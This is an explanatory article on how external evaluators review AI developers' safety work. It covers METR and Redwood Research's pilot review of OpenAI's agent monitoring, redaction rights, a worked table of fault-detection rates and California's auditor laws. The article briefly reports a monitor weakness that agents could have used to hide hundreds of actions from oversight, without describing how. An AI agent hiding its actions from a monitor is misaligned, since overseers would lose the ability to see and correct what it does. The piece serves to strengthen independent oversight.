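The clearest evidence that access helps comes from a trial that began before any of these pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to study how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Someone with only a published description of the monitor would have been very unlikely to find these weaknesses. OpenAI says it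 has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this.

Reviewers can do little with access if they lack the time to use it. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

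Reviewers' closeness to a company can also leave the public with less information. OpenAI received 61 pages from the July trial, while everyone else got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not say independently what OpenAI had redacted. Under their November terms, Apollo and Transluce can at least explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

Suppose one safety finding in ten has a serious fault, and no reviewer reports a fault that isn't there. A reviewer with only public documents catches 40% of the faults and publishes them all. An embedded reviewer catches 80%, but the company removes 40% of those from her report.

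| Reviewer | Serious faults that leave a trace in the public report | Chance of a serious fault when the report shows none |
|---|---|---|
| Has only public documents | 40% | 6.3% |
| Embedded, and can't mention redactions | 48% | 5.5% |
| Embedded, and says when the company removed a finding | 80% | 2.2% |

In the second row, the reviewer's extra access gives the public hardly more reassurance than an outsider's review could. In the third, a report that lists no faults and has no notice of a removed finding is much more reassuring. If there is a notice, readers won't know what the company removed, but they will know not to treat the report as clean. The company's board should always receive the full report, since it can act on a fault that would be dangerous to publish.

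The right to describe redactions does not solve every problem. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although these may be the most capable models a developer has. An evaluator who hopes the company will invite her back may also soften her own report, which leaves no redaction to describe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this worry with CNBC, asking whether an auditor's business would dry up after an unfavourable report. Transluce refuses payment, which helps, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access could still lose that access.

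Someone other than the developer could choose and pay the evaluators. In September, California passed two laws that move in this direction, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a public register of AI auditors. Fathom, the policy group that proposed such organisations, wants governments to license them because its chief executive fears that evaluators who rely on developers for income will start "rubber-stamping" the developers' work.

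Until such a system exists, a safety team should use both kinds of reviewer and ask them different questions. A reviewer who has only the public report can judge whether its argument is coherent and has no relationship with the staff to protect, while one with inside access can check whether the tests were run as the report describes. For the biology finding, the company could first send the outside biologist the argument and ask for her doubts and her own estimate in writing. It could then give her a week on site with the raw results and the people who produced them. Her contract should let her say publicly which results the company refused to show her, even if it bars her from ever describing the ones she saw.
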